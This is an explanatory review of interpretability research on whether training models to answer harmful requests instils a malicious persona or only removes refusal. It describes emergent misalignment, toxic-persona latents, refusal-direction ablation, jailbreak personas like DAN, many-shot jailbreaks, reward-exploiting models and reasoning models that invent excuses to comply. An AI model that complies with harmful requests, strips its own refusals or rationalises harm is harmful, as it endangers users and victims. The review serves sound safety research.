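Training on answers to harmful requests could reduce the loss by moving the model towards either a malicious character or an obedient one. Researchers could also apply Wang and colleagues' loss test here, by steering the model towards the toxic persona before this training and measuring whether its loss on politely written answers to harmful requests falls. A lower loss would favour the malicious-character view, particularly if steering towards plain obedience reduced it less.

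### Replication in open-weight models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders could not check the findings on the same model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public weights and existing SAEs: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice from the same field.

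Vetter and colleagues compared these two copies with each other, whereas Wang and colleagues had compared a fine-tuned model with the original. Changes that come from training on medical questions alone should occur in both copies and so cancel out. Training on bad advice produced misaligned answers in 17 to 35 per cent of samples on eight general questions, while training on good advice almost never did.

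Most of the 200 latents that rose most had no evident connection with misalignment and concerned things like prompt structure. Among the rest, the same groups appeared in all four models. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Refusal latents fell even though the training questions came from ordinary advice domains and Domingues and colleagues found that emergent misalignment left average refusal rates nearly unchanged. Apparently, refusal latents can weaken without a matching change in how often a model refuses.

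Vetter and colleagues chose 126 latents across the four models based on descriptions that suggested a link to misalignment or safety. Steering with 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned with no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The latent with the strongest effect was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 that activates on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

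That latent was exceptional. The best one in Qwen reached only 16 per cent. Vetter and colleagues compared the chosen latents with random ones in three models, where the chosen latents averaged between 2 and 5 per cent. The random latents, drawn from the same 200 that had risen most, averaged 0.2 per cent or less. So the effect was specific to certain latents, but most of those with sinister descriptions had little effect.

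Only some of the successful latents represented a villain. In Gemma 2, the three strongest produced megalomaniac declarations, moralising about gender roles and calls for collective action. Subtracting the megalomaniac latent from misaligned copies of Gemma 2 cut misalignment to below 1 per cent in all three domains. But the latents that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. So even if a direction can make a model misbehave, fine-tuning may have caused the misbehaviour through a different one.

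Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text these latents might have come from. The models' pre-training data is not public, so they searched a million documents from an open web collection for the ones that activated each latent most. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic commentary on unrelated subjects. If a persona comes from text like this, fine-tuning on the same text might bring it back.

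Training on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues paired the documents with suitable questions and removed leftover web formatting while keeping the content and tone. The highest misalignment rate after training on these pairs was 4.6 per cent, in a copy of Gemma 3 that gave incoherent answers almost a third of the time. When GPT-4o-mini used the documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers, misalignment in Gemma 3 rose to 10.4 per cent, with fewer than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Pairs based on documents chosen for Gemma 3's latent also caused misalignment in Gemma 2.

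The villainous content still made a difference. Under the same training settings, synthetic pairs based on random documents produced 4.0 per cent misalignment in Gemma 3, compared with 10.4 per cent for pairs based on the selected documents. The synthetic pairs differed from the human-written ones both in having the form of a real answer to a question and in being written by a language model, so it remains uncertain why the human-written pairs failed.

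Wang and colleagues also got incoherent answers when they trained GPT-4o on human-written data, which included insecure code from public repositories and poor answers to maths questions. Misaligned answers appeared mainly alongside incoherent ones, harmless human data was nearly as bad, and latent #10 was not very active. Both problems shrank when GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the datasets. Human writing may differ so much from a chat model's usual output that training on it disrupts the model before it can adopt any persona.

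Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pre-training to the assistant role. On this interpretation, training on text about villains is different from training on conversations in which the assistant plays one. Compliance data has the form that worked, a user's request followed by the assistant's reply, but its content is less clearly villainous because the user is the one who wants to do harm.

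### Which latents cause the behaviour

Model diffing tests only the latents that changed most, and these may not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour. A latent's activation can rise sharply because the model has adopted a new sentence structure, while a latent that rises only slightly can strongly affect whether the model recommends a crime. In the four open-weight models, Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a latent had risen and how well it worked in steering.

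Steering tested the effect of latent #10 directly, so the objection does not undo those results, but it does mean that stronger latents could have been missing from the 1,000 candidates. Two members of the original OpenAI team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), made this point in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* and proposed a different way to choose the candidates.

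Their method, attribution, estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. The ideal test would reset one latent to its usual level and see how much less probable the answer became, but repeating this for two million latents would take far too long. Attribution approximates the result for all of them from a single calculation:

attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *d* is the latent's direction, *a* is the current activation and *ā* is its average over many prompts. The gradient *g* is the rate at which the loss on the answer changes with the activation. A latent scores highly only if it is more active than usual and its activity makes this answer more probable.

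Suppose latent A is 3 units above its average and each extra unit reduces the loss by 0.2, so its attribution is 0.6. Latent B is 10 units above its average, but each extra unit reduces the loss by only 0.01, so its attribution is 0.1. B ranks higher by activity, but A ranks higher by attribution. The approximation works well only if the effect per unit stays roughly constant between a latent's average and current levels.

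Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of the model's replies, each pair containing one misaligned and one aligned reply to the same prompt. Subtracting one attribution from the other removed much of what the two replies had in common. They then steered with the 100 latents that had the largest differences in attribution, and with the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

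Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the comparison on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, and attribution again did better. Unexpectedly, the same latent ranked first in both cases. They call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to long, emotionally charged political argument. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent. It seems to represent an inflammatory tone more than a wicked character, which is a reason to be cautious about treating every latent that causes misalignment as a persona.

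They expect ranking by change in activity to perform even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many behaviours at once. Compliance training often covers many kinds of request, so attribution might work better there. But attribution needs malicious and decent answers from the same model to the same question, and a model that had lost only its refusals would give no malicious answers to everyday questions. Researchers could compare the model's harmful answers with refusals instead, but that would identify the latents that make it comply, which might be unrelated to malice.

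## The case that answering harmful requests teaches a bad character

Supporters of the bad-character view argue that an answer is evidence about the kind of speaker who would give it. Someone who readily explains how to defraud a pensioner is more likely to be a bad character than a conscientious assistant, so training a model on several thousand such answers should make it more like a bad character.

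Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain this reasoning most fully in their persona selection model. Their main example is insecure code, so applying their reasoning to fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests requires a further inference, and most of the disagreement is about that inference.

### Training answers as evidence about the speaker

According to the persona selection model, pre-training leaves a language model with many hypotheses about "the assistant", such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. When developers then post-train the model on a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a mixture of characters, and the content of a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

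Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably not a competent, ethical programmer, and might be malicious, sarcastic, or trying to sabotage the customer. Training a model on that code strengthens all three hypotheses about the character it should play, and characters like these also say alarming things on other subjects.

The same reasoning applies to results unrelated to bad character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training had included no examples of German answers. Both results make sense if training changes the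 model's representation of who is speaking, and neither looks like copying.

The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would answer *x* with *y*

Marks and colleagues say only that post-training can be viewed as this kind of update, not that it calculates one. The illustration below uses invented numbers and only three characters. It compares two training examples: one in which the assistant writes a phishing email on request, and one in which it gives dangerous advice to a trusting user.

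| Character (invented numbers) | Weight before | Chance of writing the email | Weight after | Chance of giving the advice | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 90% | 0.01 | 9.1% | 0.01 | 47.6% |
| Obedient assistant | 9% | 0.90 | 81.8% | 0.01 | 4.8% |
| Malicious character | 1% | 0.90 | 9.1% | 0.90 | 47.6% |

The phishing email raises the weight of the malicious character from 1 to 9.1 per cent, so compliance is some evidence of malice. But the obedient assistant is equally likely to write the email, so further examples of the same kind can't change the ratio between the two characters' weights. Because the obedient assistant started with nine times the weight, the malicious character's weight never passes 10 per cent. With the dangerous advice, a second example raises the malicious character's weight to almost 99 per cent.

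That ceiling holds only if the two characters are equally likely to write each answer, and in practice their wording would differ. If the malicious character were 1 per cent more likely to write each answer, 1,000 independent examples would multiply the odds of malice by about 21,000. The same difference in favour of the obedient assistant would make malice very improbable. Real examples are not independent, since a single model may write them all in the same style, so the effect would be much weaker. Even so, the tone of the answers could largely determine which character the model learns.

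### Jailbreaks and lawless characters

The invented weights are also based on the assumption that obedient assistants are much more common than malicious ones among the characters a model knows. If a model mostly associates answering every request with malicious characters, training it to comply would be more dangerous. Jailbreaks offer some evidence about whether models make this association.

In GPT-4o, jailbreaks that assign a lawless character strongly activate the toxic persona latent. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models with graders that rewarded insecure code and wrong advice about health, law and cars. These models began to mention lawless characters such as "DAN" and "AntiGPT", although the graders had not rewarded answers to forbidden requests. This suggests that, in these models, the character that gives bad advice overlaps with the one that has no rules. The strongest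 latent that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 3 is also consistent with this, because it responds to requests for either an uncensored assistant or an evil one.

These associations lead from bad advice to lawlessness, but the bad-character view requires them to lead from lawlessness to bad advice. Even if most characters who would give a user dangerous advice are rule-breakers, most rule-breakers would never give such advice. Jailbreaks also activate the toxic persona latent much less when they don't assign the model a character.

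A many-shot jailbreak is the closest equivalent to compliance fine-tuning within a single conversation. It fills the prompt with examples of the assistant answering harmful requests, and the model then answers another one. Marks and colleagues interpret these examples as overwhelming evidence that the assistant complies with all requests. Even in their account, the examples directly support a conclusion about compliance, and concluding that the assistant is malicious would require further evidence.

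Su and colleagues fine-tuned models to be evil, then attacked them with prompts framed to suit that character. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful detail. The attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on the original models, but 76 per cent of the time on the evil Llama-3.1-8B and 81 per cent on the evil Qwen2.5-14B. In the evil Qwen model, successful attacks produced much higher projections onto the evil persona vector than direct harmful requests that failed.

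In this comparison, the successful attacks differed from the failed requests in framing as well as in whether the model answered. A direct request that succeeded would have shown whether compliance alone raises the projection. Su and colleagues also averaged the projection over the response, so they compared harmful text with text that didn't provide the harmful content. They describe this evidence as correlational.

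Their results for other models suggest that a character can comply because it is too eager to please, without being evil. Versions fine-tuned to be sycophantic gave usable harmful answers to 56 per cent of attacks in Llama and 45 per cent in Qwen. The evil versions complied more often.

Wang and colleagues report one result that fits the bad-character view more directly. When they rewarded wrong answers, a helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Training to answer everything might have already moved the helpful-only version closer to a bad character. However, in reinforcement learning a model can only be rewarded for answers it produces, and a model that refuses less produces more harmful answers to reward. The difference did not appear when they trained GPT-4o on ready-made answers, which makes this second explanation more plausible.

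### Removing and adding a persona subspace

If training spreads misalignment through the model's representation of the speaker, preventing the model from representing a bad speaker should stop the spread. Nadaf (2026), an independent researcher working alone, tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Nadaf took answers written under a neutral prompt and had the model read each one twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a system prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to extract a subspace (a set of directions taken together) for each of four unrelated domains. The four subspaces overlapped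 657 times as much as random ones would, and 82 per cent of their shared core lay outside a comparable core for writing style.

All of this came before any harmful training. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations. For an activation *h* and perpendicular unit vectors *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the operation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*₁)*v*₁ − (*h* · *v*₂)*v*₂ − …

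so that the projection onto every direction in the subspace becomes zero. With ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 per cent of answers were misaligned. With the subspace removed throughout training, none were. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent.

Nadaf also added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful training. Misalignment rose with the strength of the intervention and reached 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. The original model therefore already had a representation of reckless speakers that could make it misbehave. Without that representation, bad advice did not lead to general misalignment.

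But removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour that the training was meant to teach, with the model's score for giving bad advice within the training domain falling from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that can't represent a reckless speaker may be unable to learn reckless advice, in which case it had nothing to generalise. Nadaf derived both results from the same alignment scores, so they are not independent. Nadaf concludes that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to portray a bad character.

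The timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent. Either the trained model had other ways of producing the new behaviour, or the intervention was weaker at that stage.

The subspace overlapped considerably with the assistant axis, so removing it might have worked by changing the strength of the model's assistant persona. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out the overlap, and misalignment was still zero. For bad advice, this favours the explanation that the model learned a bad character over the explanation that its assistant persona weakened.

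If the inference argument is right, bad advice on several subjects should also reveal more about a speaker than the same amount on one. Nadaf found 26.9 per cent misalignment after training across four domains and an average of 15.4 per cent after training on one, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability of misaligned answers, showed a small effect in the expected direction, but the effect reversed when Nadaf also accounted for changes in the probability of aligned answers.

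None of these experiments trained the model to answer harmful requests. Writing a phishing email for a stranger is arguably reckless, so compliance training might use the same subspace. Researchers could check by removing the subspace during compliance training. If the model still learned to comply, that would show that it doesn't need to represent a reckless speaker to do so.

### When the user asks for the harm

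The main objection to the bad-character view is that the user asks for the harm in compliance data, so complying isn't evidence of malice.

An experiment in the original study of emergent misalignment supports the objection. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. This change largely eliminated the broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues compare training on requested code to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. That praise teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

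In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general technique. They train a model with a system prompt that calls for an unwanted trait, then test it without that prompt. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks in Spanish, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

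Tan and colleagues then tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code and another contained answers that exploited flaws in how a task was scored. In the third, the assistant expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the prompt. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors did not.

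Training GPT-4.1 on the dataset of unusual tastes made it misaligned even though the answers are harmless, while training on popular tastes did not. This gives the bad-character view some unexpected support. If training the assistant to like bad music can shift it towards malice, training it to agree to write phishing emails might do so too.

Innocent motives can't fully explain why inoculation works, because an instruction to be evil doesn't excuse insecure code the way a teacher's request does. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. To test this, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against learning Spanish about as well as a prompt that mentioned the language. A similar prompt for a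 character who wrote in capitals had a weaker effect.

A harmful request is a poor inoculation if inoculation works by making the trained answer less surprising. The original model would probably give flawed code to a security teacher who asked for it, but it predicts that the assistant will refuse a fraudster who asks for a phishing email, so a compliant answer is still surprising. The request explains what the email says but not why the assistant agreed to write it. This is a good reply to the objection because it shows that training still has to change something about the assistant, but that change could be greater obedience without malice.

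Inoculation may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues tested models trained on the educational version of the insecure code. These models gave no misaligned answers under the default prompt, but a small fraction of their answers were misaligned when the system prompt was about teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model gave no misaligned answers even with the teaching prompt, so training had apparently tied the misalignment to educational contexts. Compliance training could similarly tie it to harmful requests, producing a model that treats everyday users well but becomes malicious when someone asks for help with a crime. Tests that use only everyday questions would not detect this.

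Tan and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning. They cite Wichers and colleagues, who found similar benefits in small open models, and Azarbal and colleagues, who used the technique in reinforcement learning to reduce exploitation of flawed goals. In both cases, the instruction permits the bad behaviour during training, and the model shows less of it later.

Nadaf's results on the educational control are mixed. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, on unrelated questions. In 69 per cent of the groups of test prompts, insecure code raised this relative probability more than the same code requested for educational purposes. This fits the inference argument, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect shared by both versions. A first step on ordinary, harmless chat favoured misaligned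 answers even more strongly than one on insecure code. Most of what this measure detects is therefore unrelated to the speaker's intentions.

The difference had disappeared from the models' behaviour by the end of training. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Each trained model gave 400 answers, so these rates represent about 7 to 32 misaligned answers, and the apparent reversal may not mean much. Insecure code also causes little misalignment in this model, which makes any protective effect of the educational framing hard to see. Still, the educational version is the control that best supports the objection, and it did not reduce misalignment here. A framing that changes the first step of training may not change how the model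 behaves at the end.

Nadaf also found that an inoculation prompt reduced how far the first training step pushed the model towards misalignment. A scrambled version of the prompt had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not train these models to completion, so it is unknown whether their behaviour would have improved.

### What obedience implies about the assistant

An assistant that helps a fraudster has shown that it cares too little about the victim to refuse. Under the persona selection model, training on its answers should strengthen characters who are indifferent to other people's interests, which would affect behavior beyond the training examples. Marks and colleagues make a similar prediction about honesty. They expect a model trained to deny knowing the contents of its system prompt to become more willing to lie in other situations, but they don't expect this of a model trained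 to say it can't reveal them.

Indifference to victims could look like broad misalignment on some tests. If a user asked for quick ways to make money, an indifferent assistant might suggest a Ponzi scheme because it would serve the user and the losses would fall on others. It would have no reason to give that user dangerous advice about a headache, whereas a malicious assistant would do both. Researchers could distinguish the two by scoring harm to the user and harm to third parties separately, instead of using a single misalignment score.

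Complying with a harmful request can hurt the user, however, as when someone in distress asks for help with self-harm. Such answers are closer to bad medical advice than to a phishing email, even though the user asked for them, so they are stronger evidence of a bad character. The evidence is also stronger when the assistant adds cruelty or harm that nobody requested, because obedience alone doesn't explain it.

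Ordinary examples in the same dataset should weaken the inference from harmful answers to a malicious character. Suppose an obedient assistant would give a particular piece of sound advice with probability 0.9, and a malicious one with probability 0.1. One such example divides the odds of malice over obedience by nine, but hardly affects the evidence that the assistant will answer any request. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect malice if the training answers are cruel or harm the user. If they are businesslike answers to harmful requests, mixed with sound advice to everyone else, we should expect an assistant with fewer scruples but no particular wish to hurt its users.

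## The case that compliance training only removes refusal

An assistant that starts answering harmful requests may still have its scruples. On the refusal-only view, recognising harm, deciding to refuse and giving good advice depend on separate processes, and training can switch off one without stopping the others. The model is already disposed to help, and refusal blocks that help when a request is harmful. Once training removes refusal, the assistant writes a phishing email for a fraudster just as it would have helped him with a job application.

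If compliance training only removes refusal, the trained model should still represent a harmful request as harmful. Its answers to honest users should be as good as before, and on everyday questions its activations should not shift towards malice or away from the default assistant. Most of the evidence so far is about whether the model still recognizes harm, with much less on whether its character changes.

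### The refusal direction

The idea that refusal is separable owes much to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, they averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, and subtracted:

*r* = (mean of *h* over harmful requests) − (mean of *h* over harmless requests)

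The method resembles the one for persona vectors, but it contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones instead of contrasting two kinds of answer. When the researchers removed the resulting direction from the models' activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Abliteration is based on this finding. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B produced a refusal stating that yoga could be dangerous.

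The name "refusal direction" may be too narrow. The models would refuse the harmful requests used to calculate the direction, so the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests could reflect refusal, harm or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use the name only to describe what the direction does.

The more important evidence for the refusal-only view is that most models scored about as well without the direction as with it on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. Preliminary experiments also suggested that their chat personality had not changed. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Its questions include conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so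 the fall may be a side effect of losing refusals, though it could also be a slight loss of honesty. None of these tests would show whether the models had started giving malicious advice.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests. They may lack the necessary information, be unable to do the task or have no body to do it with. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of declined requests, some harmful and some not. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

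Steering more strongly along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The manner of refusal differed between directions. One direction produced reminders that the model was not human, another produced brief expressions of confusion, and others produced moral judgements or legal warnings. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of latents common to all the kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to particular styles or subjects.

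So refusal is not a single direction. But it can be complex and still be separable from the assistant's character, which is what the refusal-only view requires. After the direction for safety refusals was removed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests they had refused for other reasons, such as missing information. This is some evidence that one part of a model's caution can be removed while another remains.

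Models refuse many kinds of request, which also makes tests of their persona harder to interpret. A model that no longer refuses to claim human attributes might say it had a childhood, and one that no longer refuses to give professional advice might tell a user to change a prescription. Both answers would look like evidence of a new, worse persona, even if training had only removed the refusals.

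### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal, which the refusal direction may mix. They read activations in three open chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text that chat software adds before the answer begins. They focused mainly on the models' mistakes, in which a model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

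At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model later accepted resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused resembled other harmless ones. By the end of the added text, requests instead resembled others that received the same decision. The models therefore seem to encode whether a request is harmful before they encode whether to refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues used steering as a causal test. They described a harmless request to Qwen2-7B and asked whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same steering made the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. If the refusal direction carried the model's judgement of harm, steering along it should have changed the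 answer too.

Their last experiment is the closest to compliance fine-tuning. They trained models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, and tracked a score for how harmful a request looked internally:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, harmful centre) − cos(*h*, harmless centre)]

A request's harm score is the cosine similarity between its activation and the average activation for harmful requests, minus the cosine similarity between its activation and the average for harmless requests. After training, the models accepted harmful requests they had not seen before, but the requests' harm scores had hardly changed.

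This is good evidence that a model can learn to comply while still representing harm. It is weaker evidence about compliance training in general, because the training sets were small and the models wrote the compliant answers themselves, so the answers were probably close to the assistant's usual style. Training on crueller answers might have a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues also report that the representation of refusal changed little, which would mean that the training largely left the refusal signal in place but stopped it from determining the answer.

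The imitation-trained models in Kabir and Tiganj's study, by contrast, largely lost the ability to say that a request broke the rules. The two results are compatible if a model's activations can retain a distinction that no longer appears in its output. The results may also differ because the studies used different models and training data.

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They extracted one axis for recognising harm and another for refusing. In early layers the axes were almost opposite, with a cosine of about −0.9, but in deep layers they were barely more aligned than random directions.

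Wu and colleagues then steered the models along the recognition axis while giving them 100 ambiguous prompts. Llama classified 42 per cent of the prompts as harmful, and in nine-tenths of those cases it produced harmful content with a warning instead of refusing. Mistral and Qwen classified more of them as harmful and refused over 90 per cent of those. Recognising harm still usually led to refusal in two of the three models, so recognition and refusal are less separate than the geometry suggests.

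A model's actions can contradict its judgement even where compliance training is not at issue. *SEAM* (2026) tested AI agents that operate computers and found that they carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harmful actions that the tests made possible. In 81 to 89 per cent of those cases, the same agents had said to stop when the researchers asked them about the action separately.

A model that recognises a request as harmful and still complies may not have a bad character. A person who knowingly writes an email to rob a pensioner seems worse than one who hasn't noticed the harm, but this inference is weaker for a language model. Its refusals depend on a trained connection between recognising harm and declining, and if training cut that connection, the model would comply while still recognising the harm. One test would be whether the model still uses what it recognises in other settings, for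 instance by warning an honest user that a plan could injure someone. None of these experiments tried this.

### Compliance after harmless training

Models can also become compliant without training on any harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models whose extra training had covered subjects such as mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60 to 95 per cent. One reasoning version, s1.1-7B, was Qwen2.5-7B further trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples.

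Yong and Bach adapted the persona-vector method to see what had changed. They extracted a compliance direction from the original Qwen model by telling it either to help with everything or to decline everything, and a perceived-harmfulness direction by telling it either to label every request unsafe or to label every request safe.

At the end of a harmful request, before any reasoning, the projection onto the compliance direction was strongly negative in the original model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B. The gap appeared in the later layers. This means s1.1-7B had become readier to comply before reasoning about the particular request.

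Perceived harmfulness is harder to interpret at that point because the result depends on how researchers compute the direction. Harmful requests appeared safe when they computed it from the model's answers, but clearly unsafe in both models when they computed it from the prompts.

The change during reasoning was more consistent. The models often wrote that a request was harmful and then gave an excuse for answering it. When a user wanted a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Across 102 cases that the researchers checked by hand, the sentence containing the excuse lowered perceived harmfulness by an average of 2.9 on their scale and raised compliance by 3.1. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, neither measure changed much. Steering perceived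 harmfulness back up restored many refusals.

When asked directly, the reasoning models still classified 95 to 99 per cent of the harmful requests as unsafe. This supports the refusal-only view's claim that a model can stop refusing and still know what is harmful. But at least when their reasoning included an excuse for answering, the models also lowered their estimate of the harm, so they did more than stop refusing. Those cases made up only 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers.

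Yong and Bach did not measure evil or any other malicious trait, so their study can't show whether one appeared. They describe the change as a more compliant persona. The excuses in the model's written reasoning fit an assistant looking for an innocent reason to help better than they fit a villain, who would not need one. But written reasoning is weak evidence of character.

Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data brought the refusal rate back above 95 per cent. The model still attempted an excuse before about 37 per cent of its safe answers, but its projection onto the compliance direction had fallen. The model's readiness to comply may therefore matter more than its ability to think of an excuse.

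### Refusal that depends on a persona

The refusal-only view treats a model's refusal mechanism and its persona as separate. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) argues that the persona controls whether the refusal mechanism takes effect.

Zhong and Li built a "compliant persona" direction for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from two sets of eight instructions. One set described an open expert who answers like a textbook or a well-informed colleague. The other described an evasive gatekeeper who withholds details, lectures the user and treats every question as dangerous. They extracted the direction in much the same way as a persona vector, using about 200 answers for each set and the activations at the last token of the prompt.

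They steered the models along this direction and gave them 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also removed a direction at a later layer, either the compliant persona itself or a random one. The figures are percentages of answers:

| Condition | Llama: refused | Llama: harmful | Llama: neither | Qwen: refused | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 | 5.1 | 25.9 |
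| Compliant persona added | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.0 |
| Added, then removed later | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 | 12.8 | 11.5 |
| Added, random direction removed later | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 37.4 |

Steering almost eliminated refusals in Llama, but more than half of the steered model's answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Most such answers are incoherent or off topic, so a fall in refusals overstates how helpful the model became to a wrongdoer. Both steered models remained coherent on 50 harmless questions.

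Removing the compliant-persona direction at a later layer restored most of Llama's refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. This test is more informative than the one behind the paper's headline figure, a recovery to 96.8 per cent. That test removed the direction at the same layer where the researchers had just added it, which simply cancels the steering. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal and that the persona determines whether the signal reaches the answer. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that internal representations were almost intact in their fine-tuned models.

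If compliance training works by strengthening such a persona, it changes the assistant's character and does not only remove refusal. However, Zhong and Li showed only that changing a persona through steering can suppress refusal. They did not fine-tune their models, so they did not test whether training away refusals changes the persona. Arditi and colleagues had already suppressed refusal by acting on the refusal direction alone, so training could in principle remove refusal with or without changing the persona.

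The direction may also partly measure willingness to answer rather than a persona. The instructions for the gatekeeper told the model to refuse, so some of the contrast between the personas is between answering and refusing.

### What small cosines can show

Zhong and Li answer that their direction is not simply refusal in reverse. They compared it with the refusal direction and with the assistant axis, the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. Their version of the axis, which follows the method of Lu and colleagues, is

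assistant axis = (mean of *h* when answering as the default assistant) − (mean of *h* when playing other characters)

These are the cosines at the layer where the researchers steered:

| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and assistant axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Refusal and assistant axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Compliant persona and a random direction | +0.012 | +0.001 |

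The compliant persona direction is clearly not just the opposite of the refusal direction. If it were, their cosine would be close to −1 and its square close to 1. The squared cosine, which is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, is about 3 per cent in Llama and 8 per cent in Qwen.

The two directions are still more closely related than chance would predict. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The cosine of −0.180 is more than 11 times as far from zero. But real directions can share features that have little to do with character, such as formal language, so a cosine this far from zero does not show what the two have in common.

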